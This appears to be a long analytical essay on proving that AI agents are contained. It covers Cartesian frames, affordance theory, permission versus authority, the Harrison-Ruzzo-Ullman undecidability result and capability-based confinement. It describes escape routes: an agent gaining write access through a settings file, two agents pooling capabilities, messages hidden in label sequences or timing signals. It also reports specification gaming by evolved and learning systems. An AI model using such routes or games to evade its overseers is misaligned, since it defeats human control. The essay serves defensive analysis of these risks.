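Cartesian frames assume that an agent can freely take any of its options in any of the environments. Garrabrant had helped state the main objection to this assumption a year earlier in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei affects the game only by pressing buttons and sees it only on a screen. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, and her decision is itself a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to have chosen differently.

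One example of the problem is a program that can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It can find a valid proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0" is then true, because standard logic counts any "if" statement as true when its first part is false.

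The company could make a similar mistake. If the agent never writes a settings file, then "whenever the agent writes a settings file, it fails to get access" is true of every log the company has, but that doesn't show what the file would do.

Garrabrant replies that a frame is a description someone imposes on a world in which the agent is embedded. He calls the division between agent and environment a "high-level approximation with known limitations", and many frames can describe the same set of worlds. This reply works well for the company's purposes because the company is not trying to reason about its own choices. It can put a settings file into a copy of the office by hand and see what the nightly program does. The result fills in a cell of the table whether or not the agent was ever "free" to write that file.

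The objection has more force when an agent's environment contains copies of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that real environments may include other agents with similar policies. Suppose access requires matching requests from two agents on the same night. In a frame for either agent, the other's request is a column, so neither can ensure access. But if both run the same model with the same notes and instructions, they will usually act alike, and the cells where only one makes a request may never occur. A report that neither agent can ensure access would then be badly misleading. A containment claim would at worst raise a false alarm, because it covers all four cells, including any that can't occur.

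An agent might also change the software that turns its text into tool calls, so that the same text has different effects. A frame can include this as an option over a whole week, if someone thinks of it. Abandoning the boundary between agent and environment causes other problems. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical ideal reinforcement learner whose policy nothing in its environment can overwrite. They modify it to predict its own actions and its observations with a single model, and prove that its predictions can then fail even in an environment that merely repeats each action back, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard correction to the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment, but they do not know whether the uncorrected agent would ever take those actions on its own.

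Frames also take the set of possible worlds as given. The nightly program's code already determines whether a particular file would crash it, even if nobody has worked out the answer. A cautious modeller could add a column for each answer, but one of those columns would describe a logical impossibility. *Category-theory-first approaches* calls extending Cartesian frames to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem.

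## Whether all the uses of a thing can be listed in advance

The formal accounts so far all begin with sets that a modeller has written down, such as the objects in an office or the actions open to an agent. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and Andrea Roli, a computer scientist, deny that anyone can write down such a set for affordances. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) is mainly about evolution, but they soon applied the argument to AI with Johannes Jaeger of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) concludes that no algorithm can find new uses for things, and that no ordinary computer program can therefore achieve general intelligence.

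These conclusions have opposite implications for a company with an AI agent. If nobody can list everything the office affords, the company can't check every route its agent might take to write access. But if algorithms can't find new uses, the company has less need to check, because the agent could take only the routes that somebody had built into it.

### The argument from the screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli define an affordance as the possible use of X to do Y. Their argument has five steps:

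1. Every object has many physical properties, and different uses draw on different ones. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts on its corners.
2. The number of uses is indefinite. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Its owner could also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. There is no reason to stop counting at 17 uses or at 213, and no way to tell whether the number is infinite.
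3. The uses have no natural order.
4. No use follows logically from another. Someone who knows an engine block only as a paperweight can't deduce that it would crack a coconut, because weighing down papers doesn't depend on hard corners.
5. The uses of a thing therefore don't form a well-defined set, and no theory built on sets can model how new affordances arise.

A thing's uses also change as the world changes. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265, and nobody knows what uses it will have in a thousand years. Kauffman and Roli accept that a model can describe the organisms that exist at one moment, but they object to models that try to specify in advance what will become possible. Their preprint, *The world is not a theorem* (2021), rules out every attempt to model the emergence of new affordances. The published version rules out only theories that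 need sets, and leaves open whether someone might invent another kind of mathematics for the purpose.

Roli and colleagues then argue that algorithms "cannot jury-rig". By an algorithm they mean anything that a Turing machine can run, including programs that learn and programs that control robots. They argue that such a program always works by deduction from a fixed "ontology", the stock of objects, properties and relations that its programmers gave it, so it can't find a new use that doesn't follow from the old ones. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways that their shapes determine. Someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape the bricks in ways that nobody could have specified.

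The argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- nobody can list all the uses of a thing;
- no algorithm can discover a use that its ontology leaves out;
- designers cannot foresee every use that will turn up.

### Sets, lists and finite strings

The appeal to set theory is the weakest part of the argument. Kauffman and Roli conclude that the axiom of extensionality fails because nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But the axiom only states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members, and it doesn't require that anyone be able to check. For example, the computer programs that never stop form a well-defined set, although no procedure can list them all. Computer scientists have proved a similar limit on predicting who can gain access to what.

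The lack of order doesn't matter either, because a set has no order, and anyone can sort the names of uses alphabetically. Kauffman and Roli also define zero as the set of all objects with no uses, then raise the problem that everything has some use. But the standard definition they are adapting concerns sets with no members, and the empty set exists even if every object has a use.

A better argument for their conclusion would start from how people count uses. Opening a tin of paint and opening a tin of varnish with a screwdriver could count as one use or two, but a set of uses needs a definite answer. This difficulty largely disappears once someone states an outcome, because "Can this person open this tin with this screwdriver?" has an answer even if the screwdriver has no definite number of uses.

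Kauffman and Roli contrast uses with real numbers, which set theory handles well. Each real number is a sequence of symbols from a known, finite alphabet, whereas future uses don't have names yet. A language model's outputs are like the numbers in this respect, because the model builds them all from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A complete list of its possible outputs of up to 200 tokens would therefore never need additions.

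Such a list resembles the Library of Babel in a Jorge Luis Borges story that Kauffman and Roli mention. The library holds every possible 410-page book, and they remark that only the meaning a reader gives a book makes it different from a random string of letters. The effect of an agent's output also depends on who or what reads it. Suppose the agent saves a file on Monday and nothing happens. If the company installs the nightly maintenance program on Tuesday, a file with the same text becomes a route to write access. The list of possible outputs is complete on both days, but anyone who sorted it into safe and dangerous outputs on Monday would have to sort it again.

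Kauffman and Roli's example from chemistry shows the same difference. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. They point out that the universe will never make more than a tiny fraction of these. On their figures of 10⁸⁰ particles each making a protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, making each protein once would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe, although they print 10³⁷. The set of these proteins is still well defined, so they can count its members, but nobody can write down what each protein would be good for in organisms that have not evolved yet.

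They also consider an objection based on Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which could calculate the whole future from the present positions of things and the forces on them. They reply that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility", and that people can't even know which functions will turn out to matter. They concede a lot with this reply, because it changes a claim about whether a set of uses exists into a claim about what people can know in advance.

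### Finding uses by trial and error

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. They accept that a planning program could find the solution if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. So a new use can follow from a description of an object even when it doesn't follow from the object's other uses. Roli and colleagues would not count this as discovery, because the program already had the premises. The distinction would matter little to a company whose agent combined two familiar facts into a new route to write access.

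The robot could also learn from accidents. A program that makes random movements is still an algorithm. If one of those movements tips the block onto a coconut, the robot's camera records that the coconut broke, a fact the program did not deduce. Roli and colleagues object that the robot couldn't tell that the block's hardness mattered and that moving it to the left did not. If the solution took several steps, there would be no sign of progress until the last one, so success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

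This is a good reason to expect the search to be slow, but it doesn't show that the search must fail. Natural selection also works on variations that arise without foresight, and that is how the fish lung evolved into the swim bladder, Kauffman and Roli's leading example of a new use.

### The circuit that became a radio

An experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002 is harder for Roli and colleagues to explain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of surprising results from AI research. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and selects candidate designs over many generations, to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The algorithm changed the connections between components such as transistors on a real circuit board. The researchers deliberately left out the capacitors that usually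 set an oscillator's rhythm. They rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, for having a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for steadiness.

The algorithm produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to satisfy the scoring rule.

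Nobody had told the algorithm about aerials or the other computers. Roli and colleagues argue that people implicitly fix a learning program's ontology by choosing its goal and scoring rule. Bird and Layzell wrote the scoring rule, but it concerned only the output signal. If an ontology implicitly includes everything in the room that could affect that signal, the claim that algorithms can't go beyond their ontology no longer rules anything out.

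The experiment is old, but it is better evidence than many newer cases because it took place in hardware. Roli and colleagues argue that the digital organisms in Avida, a simulated world of evolving programs, can exploit only the food sources that its programmers had made edible. They could make the same argument about an agent that exploits a bug in a simulator, since the bug was in the code from the start, but not about radio waves in a laboratory.

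### MacGyver problems

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, give a formal definition of problems that call for improvisation. They named them after a television secret agent who escaped from danger with things like paper clips and rubber bands. The definition uses three nested planning models, each made of states, actions and transitions between states:

- the universe contains everything that any agent could perceive or do;
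- the world, *W*, is the part of the universe open to agents with a particular kind of body and senses;
- the agent's subdomain, Σ, is the part of *W* that the agent currently knows about.

A MacGyver problem is a goal that the agent could reach in *W* but cannot reach in Σ. (The printed formula is stricter, since it requires every newly reachable state to satisfy the goal, but the examples need only one that does.) To solve the problem, the agent has to extend Σ by exploring, taking advice or examining itself until it can reach the goal.

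In one example, a robot has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver. Its action for engaging a screw accepts only tools designed for the purpose. If the robot relaxes this condition, it can try a coin, and if the screw is in a deep hole, it can hold the coin with pliers. In another example, a robot has to move a block without touching it. It can cover the block with a towel and push both.

The office agent would face a MacGyver problem if its task required write access and it could write a settings file but didn't know that the nightly program would carry out the file's instructions. The transition from "file saved" to "access granted" would be in *W* but not in Σ. Reading the document that explains the program would add that transition to Σ.

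Sarathy and Scheutz prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a problem is of this kind. There are finitely many states, so the algorithm can search all of *W* and Σ. The proof assumes that someone has already written *W* down, so it does not refute Roli and colleagues. The result is also of little practical use, because the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. This means the memory needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the length of its description. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states.

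But to solve a MacGyver problem, an agent needs only Σ, plus some way to recognize that it is stuck and some way to try things. An inspector who wants to certify that no solution exists needs much more knowledge, either the whole of *W* or an argument that covers the parts nobody has described.

*Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that this definition suits planning problems better than systems that learn. A language model has no explicit list of the actions it knows, so it is hard to say which actions its Σ includes. Its training data may have described programs controlled by settings files, yet the model may suggest using one only when its prompt contains something relevant.

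### A benchmark of unusual uses

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find unusual uses for household objects. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, first wrote an inventory of 3,816 objects, divided into 26,238 parts, with 157,427 uses, or about 41 per object. For each use, it lists what someone must first do to the object, what the surroundings must contain and what the thing acted on must be like. For example, glass can cut something softer than itself if someone first breaks it to make a sharp edge.

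The researchers then worked backwards from selected uses to produce about 14,000 tasks. In each one, a model reads a household problem and descriptions of the available objects and their parts, but not the list of uses. It has to choose the object and part that would best solve the problem. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds also tried 100 of the tasks.

| | Right object | Right object and part |
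|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| People | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Qian and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the strain of keeping track of so many written descriptions. Whatever the reason, people scored low too, so the models' low scores can't show that algorithms lack an ability that people have. High scores from the models would not have refuted Roli and colleagues either, because the descriptions state the relevant physical properties in advance. That is one of the conditions under which Roli and colleagues accept that a program can find a use.

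The models did worst when the intended use was rare, with few similar uses in the inventory, while people's scores depended less on this. When the models had to ask for the descriptions one at a time, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and it answered after an average of 2.4 turns. These models explored little and favoured familiar uses, though newer models have since overtaken them. If a similar model wrote an inventory for a company, the inventory would probably be least complete where surprises are most likely.

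A benchmark with one correct answer per task can also miss other solutions that work. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, an AI judge rated the feasibility of its plans at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for its correct answers. The judge nearly always preferred the intended answer, and most failures across all the models involved a physical mistake. But a claim that an agent is contained has to cover clumsy solutions as well as the best one.

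### Mathematical discovery

Roli and colleagues also cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling around a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. They consider each step from one room to the next an insight, and write that the insight itself "is not algorithmic."

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking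 programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Alpöge directed much of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Roli and colleagues could therefore attribute some of the insight to him, but they would still have to explain how a program running on digital computers made that suggestion. If they called it a recombination of ideas from Claude's training data, they would have to accept that recombination can supply a crucial step in a proof that mathematicians had sought for over 160 years.

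The proof has no human-readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. If insight means understanding why something is true, this suggests that a discovery can go well beyond anyone's insight. Similarly, a route to write access would work just as well if nobody understood it.

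### Jaeger's later defence

Jaeger (2023) had already made a version of the argument that depends less on mathematics, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including long and intricate proofs, but argues that they are limited to small worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism first has to work out what its problem is.

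Jaeger argues that no algorithm can list all the uses of a thing in advance, because it would face an infinite regress. To search for the relevant features of a situation, a program needs a defined search space, but defining that space already requires knowing which features are relevant. In his view, living things avoid the regress because they build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, beginning with staying alive. Even a bacterium has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

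However, natural selection produced those mechanisms without the bacterium having to define a search space. Training can similarly give a model reliable ways of picking out what matters. Bird and Layzell's circuit was not alive and had no goals of its own, yet selection connected it to a feature of the laboratory that its designers had not considered relevant.

Roli and colleagues also hold that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, probabilistically or otherwise, so that its own history has no effect. This describes the office agent poorly, because what it writes depends on its trained weights and the notes it has saved, as well as on the latest email.

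Part of the disagreement is about what "affordance" means. Roli and colleagues hold that affordances exist only for beings with goals, so an algorithm has none. Gibson holds that a postbox affords mailing letters even to someone with no letter to post, and on that view it doesn't matter whether an agent really wants anything.

Jaeger concludes that an autonomous general intelligence operating freely outside its computing environment is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry about narrower systems instead. But he accepts that an algorithm can affect the physical world by influencing its users or through hardware. The office agent can affect the world in similar ways, by emailing people and writing files that other software reads. The company gives it a goal with every task, so it doesn't need one of its own.

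### What an inventory is good for

The evidence that designers cannot foresee every use is much stronger. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers eventually learned to ride on boxes to get past the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing walls. In a simulated battle, agents learned to leave the zone where the training software controlled them, so that the game's own program took over and fought for them.

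Another group of researchers removed a rule that restarted a simulated walking robot whenever it fell over. They had assumed a robot couldn't move forward if its feet rarely touched the ground. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips.

Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can estimate how much a list of uses leaves out, because a probability requires a known range of possible outcomes, and for future affordances "we do not even know what can happen". This seems too pessimistic for one office over the next week. The company could ask new testers to look for ways to get write access, then count those missing from its list. If the testers keep finding more, the list is plainly incomplete, but finding none is evidence only about people who search as they did, in the office as it was that week. A new tool or a better model would make the result out of date.

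A list of uses is therefore best read as a record of the routes that someone had found by a given date. Other routes may still exist. Even the upper approximation of a rough affordance allows only for hidden differences among things that someone has already listed.

To rule out an outcome, the company needs a reason that covers even the uses nobody has thought of. For example, we can know without listing a screwdriver's uses that none of them will yield more energy than goes into it. Similarly, a well-sealed metal box around Bird and Layzell's circuit board would have kept out the other computers' radio waves, however the algorithm had set the switches. But the box would not have guaranteed a working oscillator, because the algorithm might have found something else to exploit inside it. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in hardware could exploit "any physical characteristic that can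 influence circuit behavior".

An inventory can also be much shorter if it starts from the forbidden outcome. The operating system records which accounts can change the permissions on the shared folder, and there may be only two, the administrator's and the nightly program's. If the company deals with those two accounts, it doesn't need to list everything that the agent's emails and files might lead to.

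## Using affordances to argue that an agent is contained

The company can't list everything its office affords the agent, but it can take away the agent's tools and connections. Much practical advice on containing AI agents amounts to doing this one item at a time. This reduces risk, but a containment claim covers every option open to the agent in every environment it might face, and separate restrictions don't necessarily establish a claim that broad.

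### Restricting one item at a time

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise deployers to control an AI system's surroundings. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on how much of each would be dangerous, but a deployer can still decide where a system runs, what it can reach and what it may do there.

The Playbook uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the infrastructure for sending email. Permissions are authorizations to use them. For example, a system may have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. An affordance in this sense is closer to a tool than to a possibility for action, since an email account counts as one affordance however well the agent writes. The deployer considers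 the agent's abilities later, when working out what each tool would let this particular system do.

For each affordance, the deployer should:

- check whether the task needs it;
- consider every action it could enable and the harm that might follow, then limit it through permissions;
- allow for the chance that a future system will manipulate users into granting it more.

The advice on permissions is similar, but the deployer should also weigh how much human oversight is lost by granting each one. The deployer should repeat the review periodically and whenever the risk changes, for instance after installing a more capable model.

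Stix and colleagues consider an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The proposed design gives it access to email, the internet, and the user's calendar and files, with permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. They remove internet access and the permission to delete, because the assistant can do its job without them. They then notice that access to files and permission to send email would together let the assistant leak any file on the device. The user could prevent this by limiting the assistant to one folder, approving each email or attaching files by hand.

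Two proposals on online forums for AI safety researchers also analyse risk by affordance. In one, the deployer sorts the ways a system can act on the world into channels, such as writing code, using tools and persuading people, then lists how each channel could go wrong and what might prevent it. The purpose is to find gaps in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Sometimes the deployer has no remedy to list. For example, if the same code has harmless and malicious uses, nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the code.

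The other proposal starts from the objects around the agent. An office chair affords sitting, but someone could also drop it off a roof, and bolting it to the floor would prevent that. The deployer should look for such constraints throughout the wider system of people and technology and combine several, much as societies combine driver training, road rules and vehicle standards. Many existing constraints, such as fines and prison, may not deter an AI, so the deployer can't assume that what restrains an employee will restrain an agent.

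These are sensible ways to look for trouble, but none of them tests whether the search is complete. If a tool's uses can't be listed in advance, reviewers can't be sure they have considered "every action" it could enable. The nightly maintenance program might not appear in the review, because nobody gave it to the agent.

Combinations also make containment harder to show. The leak in the inbox example needs both file access and sending, so someone who reviewed each separately could approve both. The six items left in that example after the two removals make 15 pairs to consider. An agent with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

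### Permission and authority

A list of what an agent may do also differs from a list of what it can cause. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

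The nightly program could give the office agent authority in the same way. Suppose a settings file can make the program copy a document into the shared folder. The agent can then change the folder's contents without any change to its own permissions, so an audit of the permissions list would find nothing wrong. If the company cares about the folder, its forbidden set should include unapproved changes to the folder as well as the agent's account gaining write access.

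The distinction also exposes an ambiguity in the Playbook's advice. Stix and colleagues base their rule for permissions on the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only what its task requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that this principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. For example, an agent that may write files in only one folder has very little permission, but its authority depends on what reads those files.

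In general, nobody can predict whether Bob will end up with access, but Miller and Shapiro explain how to calculate a bound on authority that gives a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The simplest bound uses only the current permissions and assumes that everyone will do anything their permissions allow. If no chain of permitted interactions connects the agent to the folder, the answer is no. The office has one chain through the nightly program and another through the administrator, so the answer is maybe.

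Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter bound. If the nightly program's code reads only a display language from each settings file, that chain is closed. To establish this, the company has to understand the nightly program but not the agent, which it can still treat as capable of writing any file. This is a great advantage when the agent is a language model and the program is a page of code. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms and of these bounds for a small programming language.

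### Two safe components that are unsafe together

Suppose an engineer makes the nightly program safer by having it reject any settings file that lacks an approval code. Staff post the code in a chat channel. The company has a drafting agent that can write settings files but can't read the chat, and a summarizing agent that can read the chat but can't write files. Neither agent can get write access to the shared folder on its own, but the two together can if the company starts sending the summaries to the drafting agent.

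Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general form of this problem. The model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that anyone who has all the capabilities in *S* also gets those in *T*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the result of starting with *A* and applying every rule whose conditions hold until nothing new appears. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, *A* is contained when

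cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅.

The office needs two rules:

- {read the chat} → {approval code};
- {write a settings file, approval code} → {write access}.

The drafting agent starts with "write a settings file", and no rule applies. The summarizing agent starts with "read the chat" and gains the approval code through the first rule, but the second rule doesn't apply because the agent can't write a settings file. Each agent is contained on its own. Together they start with both affordances, so the first rule adds the approval code and the second then adds write access.

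Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be contained even when their union is not. The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule that requires two of them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The paper's contribution is to set it out for AI agents built from separate components.

A simple graph, in which each arrow means that one capability is enough to obtain another, cannot express the "and" in the second rule. The modeller can draw arrows to write access from both of its conditions or leave them out:

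| Capabilities held | Write access in fact | Graph with both arrows | Graph with neither arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a settings file | No | Yes | No |
| Approval code | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

A single arrow doesn't work either, because it gives a false alarm for the capability it starts from. In any such graph, if two agents can reach something together, at least one of them can reach it alone. A company that used the graph without arrows would approve the two agents separately and have no reason to examine the pair.

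The graph with both arrows is crude but safe. If two agents pass its containment check separately, they also pass it together. However, it treats any agent that can write a settings file as uncontained, which would rule out many useful agents. A modeller could also give every combination of capabilities its own node, as an MDP gives every situation its own state. That would represent "and" correctly, but 20 capabilities have over a million combinations. Spera's rules need only the 20 capabilities, and the time to calculate a closure grows linearly with the size of the rule list.

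Rules that require several things at once are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. The figure doesn't show how often such rules lead to anything forbidden.

The closure also provides part of the updating rule that the MDP lacks, because the company can run the calculation again when it adds a tool or learns of a new rule. Spera describes a "near-miss frontier" of capabilities that would each complete some rule if the agent gained them, and states that every safe extension of an agent's capabilities begins with one of these. That isn't so when a rule lacks two of its conditions, because gaining the first does not complete the rule. If the company checks two planned changes separately against today's office, it can therefore clear both and still be wrong about their combined effect. It has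 to check the second change against the office as it will be after the first.

As with Cartesian frames, a contained agent stays contained if it loses a tool, but may not if the office loses a safeguard. For example, removing the approval check from the nightly program would reopen the original route. To represent this, the modeller has to treat the absence of the check as making a new rule available.

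The theorem about unions also assumes that the components pool what they have. Two agents that can't communicate don't combine in this way, so keeping them apart is a legitimate defence if the company can show that they are apart. Colleagues are also components, so if most of the staff can read the chat, the drafting agent and one helpful colleague can do everything that the two agents can.

As with every inventory, an omission can hide a route: without the second rule, the calculation would clear the pair.

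### Whether a right can leak

Knowing all of a system's rules for granting access isn't always enough to determine whether someone could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can decide this for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, a command might let anyone who controls a folder give another user the right to write in it.

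Langweg's lecture slides formally define a starting table as safe for a right *r* if no sequence of commands leads to a table in which a further command can enter *r* in a cell that lacks it. Taken literally, this definition counts every legitimate grant as a leak, so a useful analysis has to leave out the commands that only trusted people can run. For the office, that would mean trusting the administrator never to grant access unwisely, which is doubtful if the agent is persuasive.

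The theorem holds because the table can simulate a computer. Its cells hold symbols, commands carry out the steps of a program, and commands that create new subjects and objects supply unlimited memory. The modeller can arrange for the right to leak if and only if the program eventually stops. Since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, no algorithm can decide for every table whether a right will leak.

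It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Miller and Shapiro write that people often misread the theorem as ruling this out, when it shows only that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules with undecidable consequences. They cite three protection systems whose safety researchers have shown to be decidable. The theorem also doesn't rule out an algorithm that sometimes answers "maybe", and a company can be cautious by treating every "maybe" as "unsafe".

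Which of the two kinds a system belongs to depends largely on what its commands can create. If no command can create a subject or an object, the number of possible tables is finite. For example, the table for an office with three subjects, four objects and two kinds of right has 24 yes-or-no entries. That allows 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible tables, which is few enough for a computer to search them all.

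The question is also decidable for "mono-operational" systems, in which each command makes only one change. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* explains that a command that creates a subject can't also give it rights, so all new subjects start out alike and the proof needs to consider adding at most one. This restriction is too severe for most offices, because an ordinary computer normally gives someone rights to a file in the same step that creates it.

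More useful systems can still be tractable. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published one that same year for which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report two errors in the 1976 paper. One is in a proof about how hard the mono-operational case is. The proof wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic, so that removing rights can never matter. Under Langweg's definition, a right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that lacks it, so deleting the right from a cell can make a later leak possible.

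A company that starts with rules whose consequences a computer can calculate can find out whether an agent is contained, at least as far as permissions go. If it lets its office grow first and looks for a proof of containment afterwards, it may have no method that works.

### A small closed interface

The company can best argue that an agent is contained if it first denies the agent everything and then adds back a few connections that it understands. It then needs a complete list of those connections, which is much easier to obtain than a complete list of dangers to forbid because the company builds the connections itself.

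Suppose the office agent only sorts documents. It receives a copy of each one and can return only one of three labels: keep, archive or refer to a person. A simple program reads the label and moves the original to the matching place. The agent has no email, no folder of its own and no network connection. For each document, the company needs to consider only three possible outputs instead of every text a language model could write.

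Miller and Shapiro describe rules that support this kind of argument. In their model, a program can affect something only by sending a message along a reference, which both identifies a thing and gives access to it. Under their rule that "only connectivity begets connectivity", a program can get a reference only by starting with it, receiving it in a message or creating the thing it refers to.

The proof of containment starts from the fact that no chain of references initially leads from the agent to the permissions list. A message can pass on only references that its sender already holds, so if no chain exists before a message, none exists after it. Therefore, no chain can ever form. The sorting program is the only point of contact between the agent and the office, so the company has to check that the program does nothing except move documents according to the three labels.

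This reasoning covers unlisted uses, and it holds for any program in the agent's position, including a much more capable model. But changing the sorting program, or the people and programs that act on its results, requires a new check.

The file-copying command "cp" shows how much unnecessary authority ordinary software has. The user gives it only two file names, so it needs the power to open any file the user could have named. With the command "cat", the user can have the system open the two files first and pass them to the program. The program then needs only those two files, though in practice it still runs with the user's full authority. An agent whose tool opens any file by name is in the same position as "cp", and the company could instead give it the particular files for each task.

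Small gatekeeping programs can make a closed design less restrictive. In Miller and Shapiro's model, read-only access to a file is access to a separate object that allows reading the file but not changing it. Similarly, the company could give a drafting agent a program that forwards edits to one document, and switch the program off when the task ends. Miller and Shapiro argue that simple programs of this kind can limit untrusted programs of any complexity.

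An agent that can only choose among three labels can still encode a message in a sequence of them. A sequence of a thousand labels can hold about 1,585 bits, enough for roughly 200 characters of text. This would matter only if a person or program read the sequence as text. The agent's authority ends at the sorting program if that program treats each label separately, but extends further if an analyst studies the pattern of labels and acts on it.

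The main drawback is that a contained agent is less useful. The sorting agent can't answer an email or correct a document. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader access as they become more capable. They also warn that future systems may persuade people to relax restrictions, or get around them in ways nobody can foresee. A proof would address part of this second concern, but the company could still decide to connect the agent to email next month.

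### What a machine-checked proof assumes

A safe design can still be implemented with mistakes in the code. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing a proof about the code and having a computer check each step, as they have done for small operating system kernels such as seL4. A kernel controls what every other program on a machine can reach. A theorem about isolation might state that no program inside a compartment can change anything outside it except through the listed connections.

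Such a theorem is much stronger evidence than a long series of failed escape attempts, because it covers attempts that nobody has made. The computer rules out errors of reasoning like those in the 1976 paper. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the machine, so its conclusion applies to the real machine only where the description is accurate.

The description normally assumes that the processor and memory work as specified. It may also leave out physical effects such as heat, electrical interference and the time that calculations take. The evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers used such an effect, and a proof about how its components were wired together would not have ruled it out.

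Miller and Shapiro set aside covert and side channels, which carry information by means that aren't treated as communication in the model. For instance, one program might signal to another by slowing a shared processor at certain moments. How much this omission matters depends on what the company wants to prevent. A timing signal can't edit the permissions list by itself, but the summarizing agent could use one to send the approval code to the drafting agent. The two agents would then be connected, although they are described as separate in the proof.

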